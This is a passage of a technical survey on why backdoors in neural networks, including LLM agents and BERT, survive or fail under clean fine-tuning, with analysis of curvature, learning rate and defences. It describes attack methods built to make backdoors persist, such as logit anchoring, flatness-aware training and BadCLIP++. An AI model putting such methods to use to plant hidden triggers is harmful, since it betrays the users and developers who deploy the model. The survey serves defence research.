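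Noise can't help where clean examples give no gradient. If the trigger is a pixel that is dark in every clean image, every clean example gives a gradient of zero for that pixel's weight in the first layer. Clean training then changes that weight only through weight decay, though it can still change how later layers respond to it.

### Measured agreement between the gradients

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients in three language models that work as software-engineering agents. They divided g_b·g_c by the length of g_b, which gives the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. For an ordinary backdoor, this was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Negative values mean that clean training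 should erode the backdoor, and after 3,000 clean updates the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. The 7-billion-parameter model had the weakest conflict between gradients and kept the most of its backdoor, but three models are too few to establish a relation.

They then built variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in agreement or mainly in initial strength. Strength here means how low the backdoor loss was before clean training. Among variants with agreement close to zero, the ASR after clean training ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of nearly equal strength, the ASR generally rose with agreement. They could hold each factor only roughly constant while varying the other, so the two effects aren't fully separate.

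The one-step formula helps explain why strength matters. The 7-billion-parameter model began with a backdoor loss of about 0.00002. When the loss is this low, g_b is normally tiny, so the first clean step barely changes the loss, whatever the step's direction. The loss can then rise five-hundredfold, to 0.01, while the model still gives the attacker's response with about 99% probability. Two backdoors that start with an ASR of 100% can therefore withstand very different amounts of clean training.

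The formula holds only locally, and both gradients change during training. Zhan and colleagues caution that their measurements at the starting weights don't predict the whole course of training, and the ASR in their runs fluctuated instead of falling steadily. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to graph networks in *BadGCL*. They prove that when the gradients agree, a small enough step on both losses together lowers both.

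### A guarantee for strongly convex losses

Local steps add up to a guarantee if we also assume, as Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) do in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, that both losses are strongly convex. This means that the curvature in every direction, at all weights, is at least some positive number, which we call σ_c for the clean loss and σ_b for the backdoor loss. Each loss then has exactly one minimum, and so does the mixed loss.

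Their first result limits the distance between the clean and the backdoored minimum:

‖θ* − θ‖ ≤ r‖g*‖ / (σ_c + rσ_b)

As before, g* is the backdoor gradient at the clean weights and r is the poisoning ratio. They write the bound in terms of the poisoned share of all the data, which is r/(1 + r). In the proof, the gradient of the mixed loss is, up to a common factor, r g* at θ and zero at θ*. It must change by at least σ_c + rσ_b per unit of distance along the straight line between them, so the line can't be longer than the bound. In the earlier example with two weights and a backdoor along the flat axis, the bound is 1.7 for r = 0.5 and 0.4 for r = 0.02. These values exactly match the shifts found for those ratios.

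The second result is that SGD on clean data from the original distribution, with a learning rate of 1/(σ_c t) at step t, brings the weights arbitrarily close to θ. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to r/(σ_c + rσ_b). Enough clean training therefore always removes the backdoor, and removal takes longer when the poisoned share is larger.

The claim that removal takes more steps as the poisoned share grows is less secure than the claim that clean training removes the backdoor. The proof assumes that θ* is farther from θ than the square of the ratio between the clean loss's largest and smallest curvatures. The two-weight example doesn't meet this assumption, because the threshold there is 10,000 and the shift can't exceed 2. With noiseless descent at a constant learning rate, the number of steps grows more slowly with the poisoned share. At η = 0.05, the distance along the flat axis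 shrinks by 0.2% per step. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,400 steps from 1.7 and about 700 from 0.4, so 25 times as much poison only doubles the number of steps.

Deep networks don't satisfy the main assumption. Their clean loss has many equally good minima, often connected by directions of zero curvature. When σ_c = 0, the guarantee no longer holds. Clean training moves the weights from θ* to whichever clean minimum is downhill, not back to θ, and the backdoor may still work there. The backdoored weights may even be at a clean minimum already.

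Weight decay restores a positive but very small σ_c in logistic regression. With a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight of an always-dark pixel takes about 28,000 steps to halve, so the guarantee holds but is of little use to a defender.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also ran experiments on real networks, and the results contradict part of the theorem. They poisoned a small ResNet once, then updated it repeatedly on clean MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, rotating or recolouring the images a little more each time to imitate data drift. They counted how many updates the backdoor survived with an ASR above 50%. All three kinds of trigger (a patch, a faint overlay and a slight warp) faded gradually. More poison lengthened survival up to a point, but beyond that survival shortened and eventually fell to zero for every trigger on both datasets.

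Li, Bhagoji and colleagues do not explain this reversal. A heavily poisoned model may have seen too few clean examples to fit them well. Its gradients on clean data would then be large, and the first clean update would move the weights a long way. In their other experiments, the researchers made sure that the backdoor began with an ASR of at least 99% and left clean accuracy intact, but they did not do so when they varied the amount of poison. Larger drifts in the data also shortened the backdoor's survival, which fits this explanation because less familiar images give larger gradients. Backdoors with more visible triggers lasted longer.

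### Removing nearby and distant backdoors

If clean training brought the weights back to θ, a backdoor close to θ would be the easiest to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three backdoored models: the one trained from scratch, the one fine-tuned from the clean model, and one fine-tuned with an added penalty they call logit anchoring. The defender fine-tuned each model on 2,000 clean images for 400 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.005.

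Logits are a classifier's scores for each class before it converts them into probabilities. During poisoned training, logit anchoring penalizes the squared difference between the new and original logits on clean inputs. This keeps the model's outputs close to the clean model's but does not directly constrain its weights. In the runs on 640 images, anchoring cut the average squared difference from 1.39 to 0.36. The ASR stayed at about 97%, and clean accuracy was 94.4% with anchoring and 93.6% without it.

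The table shows how far each defence removed the backdoor. The ranges cover the runs on 640 images and on the full training set.

| Backdoored model | Distance from clean weights | Removal by clean fine-tuning | Removal by distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 44.1 | complete | complete |
| Fine-tuned from the clean model | 1.5–2.1 | partial | almost complete |
| Fine-tuned with logit anchoring | 1.3–2.2 | none | almost complete |

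Closeness to the clean weights did not predict easy removal, since fine-tuning completely removed only the most distant backdoor. Distance also does not explain the difference between the other two, because the anchored model was slightly closer than the ordinary one with 640 images and slightly farther with the full dataset.

A backdoor near the clean weights can be hard to remove because its shift lies mostly in flat directions of the clean loss, which clean training reverses slowly. With momentum included, the learning rates in the removal test add up to an effective total of about 20. If the loss were quadratic, a shift along a direction with curvature 1 would vanish in that time, but 45% of it would remain with a curvature of 0.04, and 98% with 0.001. So a short shift in a very flat direction can last longer than a long shift in a steep one.

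To remove the backdoor, fine-tuning only has to reach the nearest weights at which the backdoor fails, so the distance of 44.1 is also the wrong one for judging removal. Some defences therefore deliberately push the weights away from θ*, and others look for a flatter minimum.

Logit anchoring probably protects the backdoor by leaving clean training with little to correct. Zhang and colleagues show that for small changes in the logits of a linear model, the rise in clean loss is a weighted version of the anchoring penalty. If a two-class model predicts one class with 99% probability, equal and opposite changes in the two logits have a weight of only about 0.01. Such changes barely raise the clean loss, but they incur the full anchoring penalty. An anchored model therefore behaves almost exactly like the original on clean inputs. The original already fitted its data well, so the anchored model's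 clean gradients should be close to zero. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not measure those gradients.

The success of the distillation defence fits this explanation. Neural attention distillation, or NAD, fine-tunes the backdoored network while training its intermediate attention maps to match those of a teacher network. Matching the teacher can move the weights even when the clean loss does not. But Zhang and colleagues used a separately trained clean ResNet-34 as the teacher, which few defenders would have. Defenders usually fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and use that as the teacher, so the teacher may still contain the backdoor. In *TARE* (2026), a study of how much backdoor defences reduce accuracy, NAD removed the backdoor in none of 14 cases when the teacher's learning rate was too low to remove its own backdoor, and in 13 when the teacher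 had lost the backdoor.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues got a result contrary to the comparison between near and distant backdoors. In their experiments, backdoors from full training usually survived longer than those from fine-tuning. They suggest that full training embeds the backdoor more broadly in the network, which makes it harder to remove. One could equally argue that a broadly embedded backdoor is easier to remove, because it shares more weights with ordinary features, which clean training keeps changing. Neither study tested where in the network the backdoor was.

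The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 50% of the data and fine-tuned for 2,000 or 20,000 steps, whereas Li, Bhagoji and colleagues poisoned 10% and fine-tuned for five epochs. The backdoors in the second study may have started out weaker, even though their ASR was usually above 98%. The clean data also drifted in one study and not in the other. *TARE* gives an idea of how much the installation can matter. It applied the same fine-tuning defence, from the standard benchmark BackdoorBench, to two sets of backdoored models. The average ASR afterwards was 1.5% on the benchmark's own models and 36.9% on the models made for the study.

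### Learning rate

Several studies have found that a higher learning rate during clean training removes backdoors more effectively. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tested this on the language model BERT. They installed backdoors at a learning rate of 0.00002, then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews for three epochs at various rates. At 0.00002, every backdoor still worked. The two older kinds of backdoor began to weaken at 0.00005 and fell below an attack success rate of 50% at 0.00007.

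At a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) was 12% for an ordinary backdoor and 18% for one installed with an earlier method by Kurita and colleagues, compared with 8.9% for a clean model. That method penalizes conflict between the clean and backdoor gradients, but favourable gradients at the start gave little protection against large steps. A third backdoor kept an ASR of 56.5%. It extended into BERT's lower layers, which clean fine-tuning changes much less than the upper ones. Above 0.0001, the model no longer learned its task properly, so a defender can't raise the learning rate indefinitely.

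The useful learning rate also depends on the task. At 0.00005, Li, Song and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor in a spam filter kept an ASR of 82% after fine-tuning on the Lingspam emails, but only 34% after fine-tuning on the Enron emails. In each case the attacker and defender used the same dataset. Enron is much larger, so three epochs on it take many more steps, which may account for much of the difference.

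Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found the same trade-off in image classifiers. When they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, the number of updates the backdoors survived fell to zero, but after 15 updates clean accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that raises the learning rate to 0.5 and then returns it to zero within each update avoided most of this loss. In most cases the backdoor didn't survive a single update, and final accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10.

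*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also found that removal depends strongly on the learning rate. Its defence, which varies the rate during fine-tuning, cut the attack success rate of one CIFAR-10 backdoor to 4.4% with 20% of the available clean data, but was less effective with 10%.

These experiments don't show why a high learning rate works, because raising it at a fixed number of steps increases both the total distance downhill and the noise. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also tried longer training at the usual rate of 0.01, and going from 5 epochs to 20 had only a limited effect. This is at most weak evidence that noise or large steps matter more than the total, because the longer training increased the total much less than the high rate did. Going from 5 epochs to 20 quadruples the total, while a triangular schedule with a peak of 0.5 averages 0.25, or 25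 times the usual rate.

Large steps may also remove the backdoor by making training unstable. While the learning rate is at its peak of 0.5, the weights can't settle in any valley of the clean loss with a curvature above 7.6, by the stability limit given earlier for momentum 0.9. They may move to a different valley, and when the rate falls, nothing in the clean data leads them back to one with a backdoor. Separating the explanations would require comparing many small steps with a few large ones that add up to the same total.

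### Architecture and dataset

The outcome varies greatly even when the fine-tuning recipe is fixed. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into three kinds of image classifier for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They then fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on a few hundred clean images, at a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs.

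| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → above 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → above 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Whether the backdoor survives depends on both the architecture and the dataset. The small convolutional network kept its backdoor almost intact on two datasets and lost nearly all of it on the third. On traffic signs, the attack success rate before fine-tuning varied between runs with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points, so those averages are the least certain.

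The small network's weights evidently did move during clean training on CIFAR-10, since its clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% in the first epoch. Yet its ASR stayed above 99% through all 20 epochs, so near-zero clean gradients can't explain why the backdoor survived. Either the clean steps were almost perpendicular to the backdoor gradient, or the backdoor was strong enough to keep working after being weakened considerably. A defender who watched only clean accuracy would have seen it recover quickly and might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

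However, Choudhary and colleagues wrote these backdoors directly into the fully connected layers rather than training them in with poisoned data. The backdoored weights were not at a minimum of a mixed loss, so the region around the clean weights may look different from that starting point. The results show how much architecture and data can matter under one recipe, but the percentages may not carry over to backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning.

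How well backdoors survive fine-tuning also varies in other kinds of model. In *Elijah* (2023), fine-tuning a backdoored image generator on 10% of its clean data left the ASR close to 100%. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), one language model's ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 6% to 37%, depending on the clean text. The number of steps needed to remove the backdoor did not seem to depend on how long the attacker had trained.

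### Batch size

A search found no experiments that vary batch size during clean fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues credit Kurita and colleagues with showing that changing the batch size can erase a backdoor, but used batches of 32 throughout their own experiments.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) varied the batch size from 1 to 32 while installing backdoors in models that describe computer code. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 80% with single-example batches to below 5% with batches of 32. Small batches give more updates per epoch and dilute the poisoned examples less, according to the study. Neither effect helps much in predicting how batch size matters in clean training, where there are no poisoned examples to dilute.

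A test of batch size during clean fine-tuning would need to keep the learning rate and the number of steps fixed. If the number of epochs were fixed instead, raising the batch size from 32 to 128 would cut the number of steps to a quarter, and that alone would make removal of the backdoor less complete. With the number of steps fixed, the one-step formula predicts that the larger batch would cut the erosion due to noise to a quarter and leave the erosion due to the average clean gradient roughly unchanged. If the backdoor depends only on weights that get no gradient from clean examples, batch size should make no difference.

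## Whether backdoored minima are sharp or flat, and what that changes

Research on defences suggests that backdoored models sit at sharper minima than clean ones, and that moving the weights to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor. Research on attacks suggests that a backdoor survives fine-tuning better if the poisoned training is designed to find a flat region. These findings mostly don't conflict, because the defence papers measure the curvature of a loss that uses the true labels, while the attack papers flatten a loss that includes the attacker's labels.

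### How sharp are backdoored models?

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and computed the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The eigenvalue ranged from 514 to 718 across eight kinds of trigger. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, by largely the same researchers, gives 20.1 for a clean model. The backdoors worked at least 99% of the time, and the backdoored models classified 89% to 94% of clean images correctly, compared with 95% for the clean model. Karim and colleagues report the same pattern for other architectures and datasets.

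The two papers describe the loss differently. The 2023 paper describes it as the loss on clean training data. The 2024 paper describes it as the loss on training data with true labels, and its proof includes triggered images in that data. But the backdoored models' eigenvalues are identical in both papers for the four triggers that both tabulate, so they probably come from the same calculation.

The difference matters because a backdoored model assigns the wrong class to almost every triggered image. If the calculation included such images, the model was not at a minimum of the loss, and the curvature there doesn't show how sharp the clean minimum is. Under either description, the calculation did not measure the backdoor loss.

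Each CIFAR-10 Hessian in the 2024 paper also came from a single batch of 200 images. On average over batches, the largest eigenvalue of a batch Hessian is at least as large as that of the full Hessian, so the figures probably overstate the sharpness of the full loss. That applies to clean models too, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Confidence might explain part of the difference in sharpness. In logistic regression, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, and it falls from 0.09 to 0.0099 as p rises from 90% to 99%. The backdoored models were less accurate on clean images. If they were also less confident on those images, their clean loss would be sharper for a reason that has little to do with the trigger.

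Karim and colleagues support the measurements with a theorem that the gradient of a backdoored model's loss has a larger Lipschitz constant than a clean model's. The theorem adds little, because this constant is only an upper limit on the curvature anywhere, and a higher limit doesn't imply higher curvature at the minimum. The proof also relies on an informal argument that a small change in a few weights is enough to disable the trigger.

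Neither paper describes any measured model as fine-tuned from clean weights, which is the main gap in the evidence about the nearby minimum θ*. The CIFAR-10 models trained on poisoned data for 200 or 250 epochs, apparently from random weights, so these results don't show whether the curvature rises between θ and θ*. A short shift in flat directions might leave the largest Hessian eigenvalue almost unchanged. Computing the Hessian of the clean loss at both ends of a single fine-tuning run would show whether the curvature rises.

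### Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

A more basic problem with comparing eigenvalues between models is that two models can compute the same function and have different eigenvalues. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is about 100.

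Many image networks have the same freedom because of batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights just before the normalization by a constant c leaves the outputs essentially unchanged and divides the curvature along those weights by c². If all the relevant weights in a clean model were 5.3 times as large as in a backdoored one, that alone would reduce an eigenvalue from 574 to 20. Such a large difference seems unlikely after similar training, but neither paper reports the sizes of the weights.

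### Does a flatter minimum remove the backdoor?

Both papers removed backdoors using 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 clean images. The table shows results for backdoors triggered by a small patch.

| Treatment | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | ASR | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 573.8 | 6,626 | 100% | 93.0% |
| SGD on all layers | 4.4 | 25 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| SGD on the last layer | 556.1 | 6,726 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
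| Natural gradient on the last layer | 2.8 | 17 | 1.9% | 88.3% |
| Fisher-guided purification | 2.8 | 17 | 1.9% | 89.3% |

The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, falls together with the largest eigenvalue and the attack success rate (ASR). The other triggers show the same association.

Natural-gradient fine-tuning changes the update to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η F⁻¹ ∇L_c

where F is the Fisher information matrix. On clean data near a minimum, this is the matrix Σ from the discussion of SGD noise, which is often close to H. If F equals H and the loss is quadratic, the two matrices cancel, and the weights approach the minimum equally fast in every direction. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance halves in 69 steps at any curvature. Ordinary gradient descent needs 17 steps at a curvature of 4 and about 1,700 at 0.04.

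*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* argues that SGD on the last layer fails to remove the backdoor because it can't escape a sharp minimum. Slow progress in flat directions would explain the failure equally well. When SGD trained the last layer for 2,500 epochs instead of 100, the attack success rate fell to 7% for a trigger blended into the whole image but only to 82% for a patch trigger. The natural gradient removes this slowness, except in directions where clean examples give no gradient.

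The eigenvalues in the table are computed over the whole network, even where only the last layer changed. A last layer that has become much more confident about clean images could produce such a drop in them by itself. So the low curvature may be a by-product of fitting 500 images very closely rather than the cause of the backdoor's removal.

Fisher-guided purification adds two terms to the clean loss, a penalty on the trace of F and a term that protects weights important for clean images. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered on average the ASR by 96 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.3. Without the trace penalty, the ASR still fell to 5.5% for the patch trigger and 4.7% for the blended trigger, compared with 1.9% and 0.4% for the full method. Most of the removal therefore didn't depend on explicitly favoring flatness.

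The exact curvatures also deserve some caution. For all four triggers that both papers tabulate, the eigenvalue, trace and ASR after Fisher-guided purification match those after natural-gradient fine-tuning to the last printed digit. Two different methods would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers, so the later figures don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

Karim and colleagues also let the attacker penalize curvature during poisoned training. The strongest penalty lowered the initial ASR from 100% to 76%, so requiring flatness makes a backdoor harder to install but doesn't rule one out. These backdoors withstood purification slightly better, with an ASR of 7.0% afterwards instead of 1.9%.

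### Sharpness-aware minimization as a defence

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

At a minimum with largest curvature λ, the worst move ε of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ. With ρ = 0.05, the increase is about 0.72 when λ = 574 and 0.025 when λ = 20. In practice, each update takes a step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

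Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can move a model that ordinary fine-tuning barely moves. For a single weight at a distance x from a minimum with curvature k, the ordinary gradient has size kx, while SAM's has size k(x + ρ), where ρ is the size of SAM's perturbation. As x goes to zero, the ordinary gradient vanishes, but SAM's approaches kρ. The weights therefore keep moving even when the model already fits its clean data, and they move most in sharp directions.

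Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, began by examining why ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rate fell only from 98% to 82%. They then ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how strongly the trigger changed their activation. The gradients were small for all the neurons, and no larger for those that responded most to the trigger, so fine-tuning left the backdoor neurons largely unchanged.

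These neurons also tended to have larger weights. The defence, called FT-SAM, therefore lets SAM perturb each weight in proportion to its size. This also deals with the scaling problem. In the example with weights a and b, limiting each weight's percentage change gives the same worst-case loss at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1).

The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The defender had 5% of the clean training data in both cases.

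| Dataset | Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ASR | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

FT-SAM works against ordinary backdoors, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on the harder dataset. Zhu and colleagues found that it shrank large weights and gave backdoor neurons larger gradients. They did not report Hessian eigenvalues, so the result doesn't show that reaching a flatter minimum removed the backdoors.

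### Flat regions that protect a backdoor

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that combines SAM on poisoned data with a further stage of training that makes the backdoor harder to forget. They also tested each part separately. The table shows the ASR of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 after four defences. Every model had an ASR above 99% before the defences, and clean accuracy was between 87% and 92% throughout.

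| Poisoned training | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | Distillation | FT-SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| With SAM only | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| With the further stage only | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone did little to protect the backdoor against ordinary fine-tuning, but protected it almost completely against FT-SAM. This is probably because the attacker and defender perturbed the weights by the same amount, so the model already had a low loss throughout the neighbourhood that FT-SAM searched. A defender who used larger perturbations might do better. The combined method was also less effective on ten classes from ImageNet, where the three stronger defences reduced its ASR to between 74% and 87%, compared with about 10% or lower for ordinary backdoors.

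Pham and colleagues explain the protection with a second-order approximation. If the gradient of the backdoor loss is almost zero, only the curvature term of the one-step formula remains. A clean step of length 0.01 then raises the backdoor loss by 0.005 at a curvature of 100, and by 0.00005 at a curvature of 1. If many steps go in the same direction, the rise grows as the square of the total distance. Suppose a backdoor fails when the probability of the attacker's label drops to 50%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69. The weights can then move by 0.12 before the backdoor fails at a curvature of 100, and by 1.2 at a curvature of 1.

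Pham and colleagues' version of the argument uses the loss on clean and poisoned data together, which they call the backdoor loss. Low curvature in this mixed loss is weaker evidence than it seems that L_b, the loss on the poisoned data alone, is flat. If a tenth of the data is poisoned and the clean loss doesn't curve downwards, the curvature of L_b in any direction can be up to ten times that of the mixed loss. Pham and colleagues also assumed that SAM had made the curvature small, and they reported no eigenvalues.

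The approximation limits how much the loss rises over a given distance, but not how far fine-tuning moves the weights. To assess that distance, Pham and colleagues measured the size of the gradient during clean fine-tuning and found that, early on, it was much smaller for their models than for ordinary backdoored ones. Small clean gradients may therefore explain at least as much of the backdoor's persistence as flatness does, which would fit the strong effect of the further training stage.

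*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that match images with text. The method keeps the weights in a wide region of low curvature, and the paper reports an ASR above 99.9% under 19 defences. The paper also proves that the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions within a region around the backdoored weights, so small fine-tuning steps on clean data reinforce the backdoor. It describes its guarantee as an upper bound on the ASR that never increases, but showing that the backdoor persists would require a lower bound. The method also controls the trigger's internal representation and protects important weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

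### How the two curvatures work together

An example with one weight shows how the curvatures of the clean and backdoor losses, h_c and h_b, affect the removal of a backdoor by clean training. The clean loss is ½h_c w², minimized at w = 0, and the backdoor loss is ½h_b (w − 1)², minimized at w = 1. Clean training starts at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01 and no noise. The table gives the number of steps until the backdoor fails, which happens when its loss reaches 0.69.

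| Clean curvature h_c | Backdoor curvature h_b = 2 | Backdoor curvature h_b = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 180 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 18,000 | 3,100 |

A sharp clean loss speeds up removal of the backdoor because it pulls the weight back harder, while a flat backdoor loss delays removal because the weight can travel farther before the trigger stops working. A model can be sharp in one loss and flat in the other, so Karim and colleagues' measurements don't contradict Pham and colleagues' results.

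If the backdoored weights are already at a minimum of the clean loss, the gradient of that loss is zero there, however sharp the minimum is. To move them, a defender needs noise, a method such as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), or a learning rate too high for training to be stable at that minimum.

### The stability limit

On a quadratic loss ½hw², each noiseless update multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

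ηh < 2

Above this limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With ηh = 2.5, each step multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by −1.5, so after 20 steps the weight is about 3,300 times as far away as at the start. Training is stable up to a curvature of 20 with a learning rate of 0.1, and up to 2,000 with a learning rate of 0.001. Momentum of 0.9 nearly doubles these limits. In a real network, the weights may instead bounce until they reach a flatter part of the loss.

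A learning rate of 0.001 therefore does little to force θ* to be flat in poisoned fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at this rate can settle at minima far too sharp for the early phase of training from scratch at 0.1. So Zhang and colleagues' premise that optimizers tend to find flat minima is weakest for the kind of training they wanted to explain.

The limit may also explain why fine-tuning all layers worked so well for Karim and colleagues. They trained their CIFAR-10 models at a learning rate of 0.01 and cut it tenfold after every 100 epochs, so the models finished at 0.0001, where even very sharp minima are stable. Fine-tuning at 0.01 lowers the limit to 200, or 380 with momentum of 0.9. All eight measured eigenvalues exceed both values. If they are even roughly right for the full clean loss, the old minimum was unstable and the weights had to leave it. The curvature along the last layer's weights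 alone can't exceed that of the whole network and may be much lower, in which case SGD on that layer alone could remain at the old minimum.

This could also explain conflicting results from ordinary fine-tuning. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data for 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01, lowered the ASR of a blended trigger to 4.8%. With the same settings, Zhu and colleagues lowered it only to 88%. Clean accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points in the first paper and by 1.3 in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which suggests that the weights moved much farther in the first. Instability would produce such a difference if Zhu and colleagues' models were less sharp, but they didn't measure sharpness.

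Pham and colleagues found a similarly abrupt effect of learning rate. On traffic signs, an ordinary patch backdoor kept an attack success rate of 93% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005, but only 3% at 0.01. Here too, the cause could be either instability or the greater total distance moved downhill.

Instability can't explain every backdoor removal. Zhang and colleagues finished training their from-scratch model at a learning rate of 0.01 and then completely removed its backdoor at 0.005, where the curvature limit for stability is twice as high. At their poisoning ratio, switching from the mixed loss to the clean loss could have raised the curvature by at most half, provided the backdoor loss curved upwards, so the old minimum should have stayed stable.

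### What minibatch noise changes

As Lavie and colleagues noted, modern networks often train close to the stability limit. Batches make it stricter when they disagree about the curvature. Suppose every example has its minimum at w = 0, so that SGD has no noise there, but the curvature varies between examples with mean h and variance s². The average of w² then shrinks only if

η · [ h + s²/(Bh) ] < 2

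where B is the batch size. Disagreement between batches therefore acts like extra curvature, and small batches increase it.

The effect is large when a few examples supply most of the curvature. If one example in a hundred has a curvature of 10,000 and the rest have none, the average is 100. Training on the full dataset is stable up to a learning rate of 0.02, but the limit falls to about 0.011 with batches of 128 and 0.0015 with batches of 8. At a learning rate of 0.01, clean fine-tuning would stay at such a minimum with batches of 128 but leave it with batches of 8. Even then, the backdoor would disappear only if the weights settled somewhere the trigger no longer works.

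## Paths and distances between backdoored and clean models

Clean training removes a backdoor only if it moves the weights out of the region where the trigger works. Researchers look for the edge of that region by measuring the loss along a path between two trained models. Some report that backdoored and purified models share a basin, while others find them in separate basins.

### Lines, curves and barriers

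The simplest path between two models with weights θ_A and θ_B is a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_A + t θ_B

Every t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network, which researchers can test on any data. For two models with about the same loss, *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the barrier between them:

max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½ [ L(θ_A) + L(θ_B) ]

If the rise in loss along the straight line between two models is close to zero, the models are linearly connected. Many papers then describe them as being in the same basin, which is a different use of the word from the set of starting points that descent takes to the same minimum. The highest loss on the line is only an upper limit on how high the loss must go between the models, because a curved path may stay lower.

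The earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with loss ½(ab − 1)², shows how a curved path can avoid a large barrier on the straight line. The weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, but halfway between them the loss is about 300. The loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, which joins them. But every path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has to cross a = 0, where the loss is ½, even though the two networks compute the same function. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) traces both effects to symmetries of the weights and gives examples in which the barrier on a straight line has no upper limit.

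To find a curved path, researchers usually fit a Bézier curve, which has one adjustable set of weights w, the bend:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_A + 2t(1 − t) w + t² θ_B

Each training step draws a random t, computes the loss at φ(t) and updates only the bend. If the loss is low along the finished curve, a low-loss path exists between the two models, which is called mode connectivity, though ordinary training might never follow that path. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight path usually has low loss only if the two models shared the early part of their training or if the neurons of one have been reordered to match the other.

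A barrier on clean data means that ordinary accuracy drops somewhere between the two models, while a barrier on triggered data with the attacker's labels means that the backdoor fails somewhere between them. If only one of the models has a backdoor, the definition is misleading. A backdoor loss that climbs steadily from 0 at one end to 5 at the other gives a "barrier" of 2.5, even though the loss never rises above its value at the worse endpoint.

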